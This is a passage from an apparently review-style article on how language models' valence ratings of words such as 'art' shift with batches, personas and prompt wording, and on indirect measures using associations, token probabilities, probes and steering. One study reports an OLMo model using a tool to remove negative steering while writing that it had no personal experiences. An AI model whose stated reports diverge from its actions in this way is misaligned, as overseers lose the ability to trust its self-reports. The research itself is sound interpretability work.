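A new batch changed about two to three times as many decisions as a small edit did. Four larger models were more consistent on the first two tasks, but a new batch still changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. Agreement with human labels stayed nearly the same because some changes improved decisions and others made them worse.

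Even a small effect on scores can change many decisions, because some items always lie close to the cut-off. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and half of them fall above the cut-off. If a share $D$ of the variation in scores comes from the batch, then two random batches lead to different decisions for a proportion

$$\frac{\arccos(1 - D)}{\pi}$$

of the items. A share of 1% is enough to change 4.5% of decisions, and a share of 10% changes 14.4%. Valence labels also depend on a cut-off, so the same reasoning applies to them.

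Xie and Alanwar also separated the effect of which other items were in the batch from the effect of their order. In their more precise experiment, the choice of neighbouring items accounted for 11% to 22% of the variation between batches on the harm and grading tasks. Most of the rest came from the neighbours' order and the item's own place in the list. Reordering Haim and colleagues' ten cues might therefore change the rating of "art" more than replacing some of them would.

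Both the texts of neighbouring items and the model's own earlier verdicts affected its decisions. Replacing only the verdicts changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing only the texts changed 9% to 26%. Decisions about the first item were steadier, since the model had not yet written any verdicts. Reordering the other items changed 4% of decisions about the first item and about 10% to 12% of decisions about items further down the list.

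The study does not test whether the changes were due to contrast or assimilation. Xie and Alanwar cite a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues that found contrast when models judged the relevance of a document after seeing other relevant or irrelevant documents.

Assimilation has weaker support. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked twelve models yes/no questions about code, online comments and meals after 5 to 50 earlier questions, most of which had received the same answer. The history changed the model's usual answer in 15.3% of cases, and the shift was about twice as large on questions where the model was already uncertain. Temkit concludes that a run of "no" makes another "no" more likely, but the reported scores appear to contradict this. Temkit defines the bias score as the change in the probability of the history's most common answer. When that answer was "no", the score averaged −0.113,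 so by this definition "no" became less likely. In a follow-up with two of the models, "yes" became more likely whether the history was mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The study is good evidence that earlier answers affect later ones, but not that models copy them.

Nobody appears to have tested contrast and assimilation in lists of words that a model rates for valence. A simple experiment would be to place "art" sixth in a list of words that the model rates positively, such as "holiday" and "friend", and then sixth in a list of words that it rates negatively, with no persona and many random orders. If "art" got a lower rating in the first list than in the second, that would be contrast.

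In a study that uses relative labels, contrast would also affect the label twice. The model would rate "art" lower because of the higher-rated words around it, and the labelling rule would then compare that lower rating with the high ratings of those same words.

### Rating before or after associating

The two studies of "art" also differed in whether GPT-3.5 rated a cue in the same answer as its associations, but neither study tried more than one order with the same model. A model might well rate "art" higher after listing "beauty" and "creativity" than before listing any associations, and might rate it lower after listing "pretentious".

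There is indirect evidence that combining tasks can change ratings. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had four OpenAI models rate business models on several criteria, either in separate prompts or all at once, and many of the ratings differed significantly between the two formats. These tasks were very different from word association, so the result supports testing the order but does not predict whether ratings of "art" would rise or fall.

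### Which changes matter most

Each of these studies counts changes in its own way, so comparisons are safest within a single study. Those comparisons point in the same direction. Synonyms and paraphrases hardly matter, as long as the meaning of the question stays the same. Asking for an opinion instead of a feeling matters much more, and so does moving an item from one list to another. Yes/no questions are less reliable than numeric ratings in many current models. The effect of reordering the options ranges from negligible to very large, depending on the model and the study.

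Valence ratings are among the more stable ratings that models give. In Kriegmair and Wulff's data, differences between models over particular words accounted for 4.8% of the variation in valence ratings, compared with 22.6% for arousal and 34.0% for how masculine or feminine a word seems. Changing the scale affected sentiment ratings less than toxicity ratings, and changing the batch affected star ratings less than judgments of harm.

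A new batch changed few decisions about whether a review deserved at least four stars, but it changed the number of stars for 16% to 21% of reviews, mostly by one star on the same side of the cut-off. Valence labels are relative, so a drop of one point can be enough to turn a positive label into a negative one. The list of ten cues is therefore a serious alternative to the science persona as an explanation of the negative result for "art".

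## Measuring valence without asking for a rating

A model may have a steadier underlying evaluation of "art" even if its ratings change with the role and the list. Psychologists use indirect measures to look for unstated attitudes in people. Researchers have tried three kinds of indirect measure on language models, based on free associations, token probabilities and the models' internal computations.

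### Free associations and an outside word list

A forma mentis network takes its valence labels from the model's own ratings. The alternative is to collect only the associations and look each one up in a list of words that people have already rated. The score of a cue is then the average

$$V = \frac{\sum_r n(r)\,v(r)}{\sum_r n(r)}$$

where $n(r)$ is the number of times the model gave response $r$ and $v(r)$ is the human rating of that response. A word that comes up once in a hundred runs has little weight here, whereas in a valence aura it can count as much as any other. Each response also has the same score under every prompt, so $V$ can change only if the associations do.

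The LLM World of Words is a collection of associations that researchers could score this way. Abramski and colleagues gave Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku about 12,000 cues from an existing study of people, and ran each cue 100 times. The prompt asked for the first three words the model associated with the cue, and gave "water", "beach" and "sun" as example answers to "sea".

To validate the data, the researchers built a network from each model's answers and simulated activation spreading through it from one word to others. The results correlated with data from a well-known experiment in which people recognise a word faster after seeing a related one. This is evidence that the associations capture which words are related, but it does not test valence.

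Mistral gave "input", "output" and "association" far more often than people did, apparently because the instructions in the prompt contained words like these. The three answers in the prompt's example are all concrete and pleasant, which may have affected Mistral's answers in a less obvious way.

Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, scored associations with an outside list in Slovenian. From a lexicon of word ratings, they took the 20 most positive and 20 most negative words that were also cues in a human association study. They asked three models what each word reminded them of, with three answers per cue, and looked up the answers in the same lexicon, where 0 is extremely negative and 1 extremely positive:

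| | Positive cues | Negative cues | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| GaMS-9B, a Slovenian model | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

All three models' associations were further apart than people's. Vintar and Javoršek suggest that this is partly because people often answer with an opposite, such as "peace" for "violence", and the models almost never do. This would explain the whole difference on negative cues only if about one in six human answers were opposites, assuming opposites average 0.78 and other answers average 0.29, as Llama's do. That seems high, so there is probably another cause as well.

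One possible reason the models' scores are more extreme than the human scores is that each model gave fewer answers. The overlaps between models in the study are all whole numbers out of 120, which suggests that each model answered each of the 40 cues only once. The human data come from many people per cue and include wordplay and private jokes, such as answering "happy" with "pot" because of a Slovenian rhyme. Such answers pull an average towards neutral, while a single run mostly yields a model's most typical associations. The models' more extreme scores are therefore weak evidence of stronger evaluations, and Vintar and Javoršek consider 40 cues too few to generalise from.

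A more basic limitation of scoring with an outside list, as with valence auras, is that the associations may only reflect what the concept deals with. A model can answer "art" with "museum" just because it knows what art is, and the score then reflects people's feelings about museums. Both studies also used only one prompt, without a persona, so they can't show whether associations are steadier than ratings when the role changes.

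### Probabilities of pleasant and unpleasant words

A model's token probabilities are available before it writes anything. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, propose a way to measure valence from them, the Relative Probability Association Metric. They put the target word $t$ into a bland sentence opening, such as "These words are associated: art and", and record the model's raw score $z(v,t)$ for each word $v$ on a fixed list $C$ as the next word. The list for valence consists of pleasant words, such as "love" and "peace", and unpleasant ones, such as "grief" and "poison". They convert the scores to

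$$p(v,t) = \frac{e^{z(v,t)}}{\sum_{u \in C} e^{z(u,t)}}$$

This is the usual formula for token probabilities at temperature 1, except that the sum covers only the listed words instead of the whole vocabulary. The target's valence is its average $p$ for the pleasant words minus its average $p$ for the unpleasant words.

Suppose the list had only four words, and that after "art" the raw scores were 2 for "love", 1 for "peace" and 0 for both "grief" and "poison". The four values of $p$ would be 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The pleasant words average 0.42 and the unpleasant words 0.08, so the valence of "art" would be about 0.33.

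With ordinary probabilities, GPT-2's correlation with human valence ratings was −0.37 for one sentence opening and 0.02 for another. Restricting the sum to the words on the list raised these correlations to 0.79 and 0.85. This is probably because some targets make every word on the list improbable, for reasons of grammar or topic, and dividing by their total probability removes this effect.

A score of zero on this metric is not necessarily neutral. "Happy" and "family" are much more common words than "vomit" and "filth", so a model may favour the pleasant words after almost any target. Hodel and colleagues avoided this problem when they used the metric to sort film reviews into positive and negative, by splitting the reviews at the median score. A "positive" result is therefore relative to the other items, just as a valence label is.

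Hodel and colleagues validated the metric against human ratings of 399 words. The rank correlations varied with the sentence opening:

| Model | "These words are associated" | "This sentence and this word are associated" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

These openings are also prompts, and the researchers chose them by testing variations with GPT-2 and comparing the results with human ratings. GPT-2's correlations are partly due to this selection, so the Mistral models are a fairer test. For the chat model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, changing the opening lowered the correlation by 0.15.

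The table also doesn't show how closely the two openings agree on individual words. The two sets of scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct correlate with the human ratings at 0.71 and 0.56, but they could in principle be uncorrelated with each other. Comparing them directly would be easy, and would be a better test of whether a word has a stable valence than either correlation with human ratings.

The study compares the metric with the same model's stated ratings. Mistral-7B-Instruct rated the words one at a time from 1 to 5, and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the metric. The stated ratings predicted the human ratings better than the metric did, with a correlation of 0.89.

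Some of the agreement between the metric and the ratings must come from their shared resemblance to human opinion. If that were the only thing they had in common, their correlation would be about $0.71 \times 0.89 = 0.63$. The partial correlation, which removes the shared resemblance, is

$$\frac{0.73 - 0.71 \times 0.89}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.71^2)(1 - 0.89^2)}} \approx 0.31$$

So the two measures share something beyond the human ratings. It might be an evaluation particular to Mistral. The 1986 ratings by American college students might also be an imperfect record of how people in general feel about words, with both measures picking up some of what those ratings miss.

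Both the metric and a rating from 1 to 5 come from token probabilities, so that source alone doesn't make the metric closer to the model's real opinion. The metric uses a list of pleasant and unpleasant words instead of the five numbers, and a different prompt instead of the rating instruction. A researcher could put a persona in front of either prompt. Hodel and colleagues use "art" in their tests of gender associations but don't report a valence score for it.

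### Probes and steering

The third approach looks inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier or equation that a researcher trains to predict something from these numbers. Most probes are linear:

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. To train a valence probe, one could record the activations for a few thousand words with known human ratings, find the weights that best predict the ratings, and check them on words not used in training. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further a word's activations lie in that direction, the more positive its score.

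A successful probe shows that information about valence is present, but the model might not use it. Steering tests for that. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running,

$$x' = x + \alpha w$$

and observes whether the output changes. If a positive $\alpha$ makes answers more favourable and a negative $\alpha$ makes them less so, the direction affects the output. Because any large disturbance can change what a model writes, researchers usually compare the result with steering in random directions. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which in practice means an open-weight model or a job at the developer.

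Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) applied both to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions to get one vector per emotion. The direction along which these vectors differed most accounted for 26% of the variation. For the 45 emotion words that also had human ratings, positions along this direction had a correlation of 0.81 with how pleasant people found the emotion.

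They also compared the vectors with stated preferences. The model chose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, such as formatting data into tables or helping someone to commit fraud, and the researchers turned the choices into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. In a separate prompt, they asked how the model would feel about each activity and measured the activations on the activity's description. The strength of the "blissful" vector in those activations correlated with the Elo score at 0.71. Steering with "blissful" raised scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain means that an activity the model chose half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time.

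Other models have a similar valence direction, but at different layers. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeated the analysis on two small open-weight models and found peak correlations with human valence of 0.76 for Apertus-8B and 0.83 for Gemma-4-E4B. Gemma encoded valence strongly in its early layers and hardly at all in its later ones, while in Apertus valence was absent from the early layers and emerged around the middle. A researcher who measures the valence of "art" in such a model therefore has to choose a layer, and the choice could change the result.

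In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) measured distances between emotions rather than starting with a search for a single direction. They gave Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B thousands of Reddit comments, asked which emotion each comment expressed, and trained a separate probe to tell each pair of emotions apart. They treated two emotions as further apart the more accurate their probe was, and used these distances to map the emotions at each layer. The maps matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

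The maps were roughly V-shaped, with neutral at the point and the positive and negative emotions along the two arms, because strongly positive and strongly negative emotions both tend to be intense. A straight line from bad to good therefore only approximates their shape. The maps may look more human than the models' processing of emotion generally is, since Choi and Weber built them only from comments that the models classified the same way people had, about 19% of the comments for Gemma and 14% for Mistral.

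### What else the direction encodes

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-14B 175 statements about values, such as whether abortion should be legal. In one format, the model supported or opposed each statement, and in the other it rated each from 0 to 9. In both, the main direction of variation in the activations predicted the answer. The two directions were most alike at layer 28, with a correlation of 0.76. This partial match is some evidence that the ratings reflect an underlying representation of the evaluation, though a direction that tracks valence can also track other things.

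When the model judged the valence of single words, the words' positions on this direction correlated at 0.96 with their positions on a separate valence direction. But the correlation was higher, at 0.995, when the model judged whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet. Lu and colleagues conclude that a single direction encodes both how good something is and whether the model agrees with a claim. Steering along it changed choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana".

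A high score on a "valence" direction doesn't necessarily mean that the model evaluates a concept positively. If "art" scored higher under one prompt than another, the model might be representing art as better, or it might be more inclined to agree with any claim in the prompt. Testing neutral claims such as "art is a short word" could help separate these explanations, because a general inclination to agree should raise their scores too.

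*Don't Ask* (2026) found a similar problem with models' numeric reports of their own emotional states. Steering the models along emotional directions moved the reports as expected, but the reports were not specific to the state named in the question. Larger models did no better. If ratings of words have the same problem, a cheerful conversation could raise the rating of "art" without any change specific to art.

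### Valence that leaves no trace in the text

The clearest evidence that models use such information in their choices comes from an experiment with meaningless labels. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built a valence direction for each of seven open-weight models from short passages that expressed positive states, such as contentment, or negative ones, such as dread. They told each model that it was in "Zone K7" or "Zone M2" and asked it to describe its experience there. The model visited each zone six times, with steering on in only one of the two zones. Finally, with steering off, it chose which zone to continue in.

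The models tended to choose the positively steered zone, but this could have been because they had written nicer descriptions of it. Berg and Kaiser therefore ran a second version in which the models wrote all the descriptions without steering. They fed this fixed text back into the model and steered only while it processed the passages about one zone. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed and draws on them later, so the steering could still affect the choice even though the words were identical. They measured the preference as

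$$m = \log p_S - \log p_U$$

where $p_S$ and $p_U$ are the probabilities of choosing the steered and the unsteered zone, and compared $m$ with its value when the model processed the same text without steering.

In five of the seven models, $m$ rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering. Steering along random directions had much smaller effects. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed, so the models were not just naming the steered zone. The other two models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, did not show a robust effect with the original question.

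The experiment shows that a few turns of context can give a label a value it did not have before, and that the model will use this value in a later choice. A prompt that surrounds "art" with unpleasant material could do something similar. The experiment does not reveal an extra source of variation in ratings, because in ordinary use nobody steers the model, and the same prompt produces the same stored results apart from small numerical differences.

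The value also seems to belong to the zone more than to the model. When Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages to describe visits by a woman called Maya, steering her visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering the model's visits had. The ratio of the two effects was between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models they tested.

Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from different stages of training and found nearly the same valence direction in all of them. But the base version, which had only learned to predict text, hardly used this direction when choosing between zones. The link between the direction and the model's choices became strong mainly during preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

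Stated and indirect measures disagreed in another of their tests. They gave the OLMo model a tool that could remove steering. The model used it in about 35% of rounds under strong negative steering, 4% to 5% under positive steering and 7% under random steering. In one of these conversations, it called the tool in the same message where it wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences.

### Does "art" have a fixed place on the scale?

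It is tempting to conclude from these studies that, since models represent valence internally, a model must have its own valence for "art" that a probe could read. This does not follow. The score of "art" under prompt $c$ is

$$s(\text{art}, c) = w \cdot x(\text{art}, c) + b$$

The direction $w$ can be the same under every prompt, but the activations $x$ change with each one, so the valence measured along $w$ still depends on the prompt.

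In an example from Sofroniew and colleagues, a user tells the model that their marriage has been going either really well or really badly, then describes a big anniversary party in the same words. In the early layers, the "happy" vector responds almost identically to the party description in both cases, but in the late layers it responds more strongly when the marriage is going well. The researchers also searched for a representation of a speaker's lasting emotional state and did not find a convincing one. The vectors mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the current passage.

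In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested how changing a model's persona affects its preferences. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story, and used the choices to estimate how strongly each model preferred each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict these preferences from the model's activations. On unseen tasks, its predictions correlated at 0.87 with Gemma's preferences and 0.94 with Qwen's.

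Adding "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt changed both the probe's scores and the choices for tasks about cheese, and the two changes had a correlation of about 0.95. Gilg and colleagues also compared harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics. Gemma's probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower without a persona, but 1.15 points higher with an evil persona.

The reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when the researchers took the reading at the end of an answer that had already carried out the request. When they took it at the end of the user's message, Gemma's gap shrank but did not reverse. In Qwen, the gap shrank at both positions.

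The direction did partly generalize across personas. The preferences of Gemma's evil persona had a correlation of −0.15 with its default preferences, yet the probe trained on the default persona predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. Steering along the same direction also controlled the choices of every persona tested on Gemma. The personas therefore seem to partly share a representation of what is preferable, while the prompt strongly influences which tasks count as preferable. However, the same steering method did not work on Qwen, and a probe trained on Qwen's default persona could not predict the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be sadistic.

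These were tasks rather than words to rate, and the personas often came with explicit likes and dislikes. The mathematician's prompt, for example, said that creative writing felt like a waste of time. The science personas in the study by Haim and colleagues had no such instruction about art. A separate experiment would have to test whether "you are a professor of physics" is enough to move "art" along the direction.

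A direction's meaning can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell true from false answers in Gemma-3-27B. After the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the probe scored false answers as truer than true ones. An equivalent probe for ethics reversed too. When the factuality probe was trained to withstand opposite day, its scores for questions about whether the model was conscious still reversed in a long conversation on that topic, though its scores for basic science questions hardly changed. A valence probe might likewise be reliable for most words but not for those the conversation is about.

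Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *From Monolingual to Bilingual*, come close to the comparison needed here, because they both asked for the valence of words and probed for it under several prompts. Llama-3.3-70B played a native speaker of English, Dutch or Chinese, or a bilingual speaker of English and one of the others, and judged whether words were positive or negative. For each persona, the researchers also trained probes to predict English speakers' ratings of the same words from the model's activations:

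| Persona | Answers that matched the human label | Highest accuracy of the probes |
|---|---|---|
| English speaker | 99% | above 99% |
| Chinese speaker | 87% | about 90% |
| English–Chinese bilingual | 83% | 92% |
| Dutch speaker | 56% | 74% |
| English–Dutch bilingual | 50% | 78% |

With the Dutch personas, the activations contained much more information about valence than the answers did. A stated judgment can therefore leave out valence information that the model represents internally.

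However, the study can't show whether the persona caused the differences. According to the printed prompts, the Dutch personas judged Chinese words in Roman letters, and the Chinese personas judged Dutch words. Many Chinese words are ambiguous without characters or tone marks, which could explain the Dutch personas' poor results regardless of the persona.

Training a new probe for each persona also hides reversals of valence, the kind of change that matters most for "art". If a persona reversed the internal valence of every word, a new probe would learn the reversed direction and be just as accurate as before. To detect the reversal, the researcher has to train the probe under one prompt and apply it unchanged under the others, as Gilg and colleagues did with tasks.

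One could train a valence probe on a few thousand words other than "art", without a persona. The probe could then be applied to "art" under three prompts (a scientist, a poet and no role), with a rating collected under each. If the ratings changed but the probe's scores did not, that would suggest the model has an internal evaluation more stable than its ratings. If both changed together, the persona would have changed the internal evaluation too, at least at the layer probed.

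Most language models process text from left to right, so in such a test the activations for "art" cannot depend on anything after the word. If the prompt named the persona after the word, the scores for "art" would be the same whatever the persona was. Scores from the earliest layers could also stay steady regardless of the persona, because every model starts with the same numbers for a token each time it appears and only gradually mixes in the context. A steady score would therefore be informative only if it came from a later layer, with the persona placed before the word, and if the same probe's score changed with a persona that should change it, such as one that openly hates art.

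## How much of a rating belongs to the model and how much to the prompt

A researcher needs ratings of several words under several prompts to tell whether a prompt shifts all the ratings together or affects the rating of "art" in particular.

### Splitting a rating into parts

Kriegmair and Wulff's equation also works for one model under several prompts, with prompts in place of models. The rating of word $i$ under prompt $c$ on run $r$ is then

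$$y_{icr} = \mu + w_i + p_c + (wp)_{ic} + e_{icr}$$

Here $w_i$ and $p_c$ are the differences between the overall mean $\mu$ and the averages for the word and the prompt, respectively. The interaction, $(wp)_{ic}$, is the part of a prompt's effect that is specific to one word, and $e_{icr}$ is random variation between runs.

Here is an invented example with two words and two prompts:

| | No role | Science role | Average |
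|---|---|---|---|
| art | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.10 |
| math | 2.0 | 4.4 | 3.20 |
| Average | 3.20 | 4.10 | 3.65 |

"Art" averages 0.45 above the overall mean of 3.65 and "math" 0.45 below it, so the word effect is 0.45. The prompt effect is the same size, because ratings average 0.45 above the mean with the science role and 0.45 below it without. From these effects alone, "art" without the role should get $3.65 + 0.45 - 0.45 = 3.65$. It actually gets 4.4, so the interaction is 0.75. The interaction is also 0.75 for "math" with the role, and it is -0.75 for "art" with the role and "math" without it.

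The variance of the four ratings is the sum of the squared effects, $0.45^2 + 0.45^2 + 0.75^2 = 0.9675$. The interaction contributes 58% of the variance, and the word and the prompt contribute 21% each.

Subtracting one word's rating from the other's cancels the prompt effect. "Art" leads "math" by $0.9 + 1.5 = 2.4$ points without a role and trails it by $1.5 - 0.9 = 0.6$ points with one. The 0.9 comes from the word effect and the 1.5 from the interaction. With two words and two prompts, the order reverses only if the interaction is larger than the word effect. The prompt effect cannot reverse the order, although a very large one could push both words to the end of the scale and produce a tie.

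"Art" is rated above the midpoint of 3 under both prompts, but it drops from first place to last, so a label based on comparison with the other concepts could still turn negative.

The interaction's 58% share depends on which words are in the example. Adding "holiday", which gets a 5 under both prompts, and "torture", which gets a 1 under both, lowers the share to 13%, even though the ratings of "art" and "math" don't change. Any such percentage applies only to the set of words and prompts used, and even when it is low, the ratings of some words may still change with the prompt.

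### How ten models differ over particular words

Kriegmair and Wulff applied their equation to ten open-weight models, from Microsoft's phi-4 (14 billion parameters) to one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models (235 billion). Each model rated 107,083 words on 14 scales: valence, arousal, concreteness, five of the senses, the age at which people learn a word (in two versions), morality, humour, social relevance, and association with men or women. Each word had its own prompt, so no other word on a list could influence its rating. Five runs per word at temperature 1 produced 74.9 million ratings.

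The equation separates a model's idiosyncrasies on particular words from response bias, its general habit of giving high or low numbers. Suppose a word averages 3.0 across all the models, and one model usually rates words 0.4 higher than the others. That model should give the word about 3.4. If its five runs average 4.0, the extra 0.6 is either an idiosyncrasy or noise. Repeated runs help distinguish the two, because only an idiosyncrasy recurs from run to run.

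Subtracting the negative rating from the positive one removes some response bias from the valence score. If a model adds half a point to every answer, for example, the extra half points cancel.

On average across the 14 scales, agreement between the models about the words accounted for 32.1% of the variance and idiosyncrasy for 16.9%. The remaining 51% was response bias and noise. To check that the method was not creating idiosyncrasies, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated 100 datasets per scale that contained none. In these datasets, the same analysis attributed at most 0.033% of the variance to idiosyncrasy.

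A model's unusual ratings were also related across scales. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's unusual ratings on one scale from its unusual ratings on the other 13, and then from other models' unusual ratings. The model's own ratings explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance. They call this coherent pattern "machine individuality".

The study used only one prompt wording for each question, so it can't show how much of a model's idiosyncrasy would remain if the wording changed. A model might rate "art" unusually high only when asked, as in this study, how "good, praising" the word is. The link between scales is some evidence against this, since each scale had its own prompt. But the prompts were similar in other ways. Most told the model that it was taking part in an experiment, and all required it to answer with only a number. A model that lacks information about a rare word might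 also rate it oddly on several scales, and those ratings could be mistaken for the model's own evaluation of the concept.

Idiosyncrasy accounted for only 4.8% of the variance in valence ratings, but its standard deviation was still about 22% of the overall one, because $\sqrt{0.048} \approx 0.22$. If valence ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on a five-point scale and idiosyncrasies followed a bell curve, they would shift the ratings of about one word in twenty by more than half a point.

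### What happens when the prompt varies too

Studies that vary the prompt reach very different conclusions about how much it matters. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) report one of the most reassuring results in *Stable Personas*. They had seven models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. They described each persona in three equivalent ways and gave the models a symptom questionnaire. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in scores, the wording for 0.5% and the choice of model for 0.3%.

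These personas described the symptoms the questionnaire asked about, so the models mostly had to repeat what the prompt said. "You are a professor of physics" gives a model much less information for rating "art". The 0.5% also leaves out an interaction between persona and wording. When the prompt described the traits with numbers instead of prose, the moderate persona's average score fell from 21.1 to 15.1 out of 36, while the high persona's rose from 28.2 to 30.1. These changes partly cancel out in the overall effect of wording. The researchers' equation has no term for the interaction, so it counts as part of the remaining 6.8%.

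In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) used vaguer personas and smaller models, and found that the prompt had a much larger effect. They gave 13 open-weight models, none above 14 billion parameters, a personality questionnaire to answer as five different people. They wrote five equivalent versions each of the persona, the instruction, the question and the answer symbols (such as 1 to 5 or A to E), and combined them into 625 prompts for each question and persona. Switching between two equivalent prompts typically moved a model's answers by half a point to one point on a five-point scale. For many questions, these supposedly irrelevant changes together explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of persona did. In most models, the instruction and the symbols mattered more than the wording of the persona or the question.

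The persona's share grew as the models got larger, so model size may explain part of the gap between the two studies. The personas probably explain some of it too. For example, a general description of someone's life may not include whether they are tidy, in which case little except the format determines the model's answer.

The size of the prompt effect also depends on what the researcher measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The prompt explained 36.4% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4.2% in how many ideas the models gave. Several of the prompts encouraged originality, and none was designed to change the number of ideas.

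The choice of prompts can matter even more than this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with four versions of the instructions. Prompt effects accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which led to many cut-off answers. Messing excluded it as not equivalent, but including it and marking those answers wrong would have raised the figure to 70%.

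Some published breakdowns of variance also combine the two effects that matter most here, which are prompt changes that make every question harder and prompt changes that affect only some questions. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variance in models' answers into question difficulty, the prompt and the run. According to Messing, prompt changes that preserved meaning accounted for nearly half of that variance, but this share includes both effects. A change that shifted the ratings of all concepts equally would leave the rank of "art" the same, while one that affected only some concepts could reverse it.

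None of these studies collected valence ratings for words, so their percentages can't be applied to ratings of "art". They do show that a researcher has to decide which prompts count as equivalent, and which words and models to include, before calculating such a percentage.

### Why repeating one prompt gives false confidence

Repeated runs reduce random variation but not the effect of the wording. If a researcher uses $V$ wordings and runs each one $R$ times, the error variance of the average rating is

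$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{VR}$$

With a single wording, more runs shrink only the second part. Suppose that equivalent wordings change the rating of "art" with a standard deviation of 0.3, that runs of the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.8, and that the researcher can afford 100 runs in total:

| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error of the average |
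|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.09 |

A researcher who uses one wording and calculates the standard error only from the spread between runs will get 0.08, about a quarter of the true value.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows what this does to reliability. The tutorial uses simulated data, in which three models grade 120 emails from language learners with four versions of the instructions and five runs of each. The percentages therefore illustrate the method and do not describe real models. The reliability of the order in which the models rank the emails is

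$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{email}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{email}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{email} \times \text{prompt}}}{V} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{email} \times \text{model}}}{M} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{all three}}}{VM} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{VMR}}$$

where $M$ is the number of models and "all three" stands for the interaction of email, prompt and model. General prompt and model effects do not appear, because they can't reorder the emails. Kishore's figures give these values, except that the row for unlimited runs follows from the formula:

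| Prompts | Models | Runs | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | unlimited | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.93 |

Runs of the same prompt on the same model agreed at 0.93, but this figure counts effects specific to that prompt and model as part of the true score. When those effects are counted as error, more runs of that prompt on that model cannot raise the reliability above 0.80, whereas four calls spread over two prompts and two models reach 0.88.

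Differences between models count as error when someone wants to know how language models in general rate a concept such as "art". But if they want to know how GPT-3.5 rates it, that model's differences from the others are part of the answer.

Confidence intervals are also too narrow with real data. Messing had models judge matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. With one judge and one prompt, a 95% confidence interval, which should contain the correct value 95% of the time, did so only 78% of the time for samples of 2,000 matches and more often for smaller samples. Adding matches narrowed the interval around a value specific to that judge and prompt.

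In an extreme case, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and asked a nearly identical question about "R.A. Fisher". The model answered yes 87.0% of the time to one and 94.8% to the other. With 168,700 runs of each question, the p-value was practically zero. The difference is real, but nobody would conclude that Fisher's valence in the model depends on the full stops in his initials. A statistically significant difference between two prompts about "art" could be just as trivial unless it is larger than the differences that harmless rewordings produce.

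### A test that compares wordings

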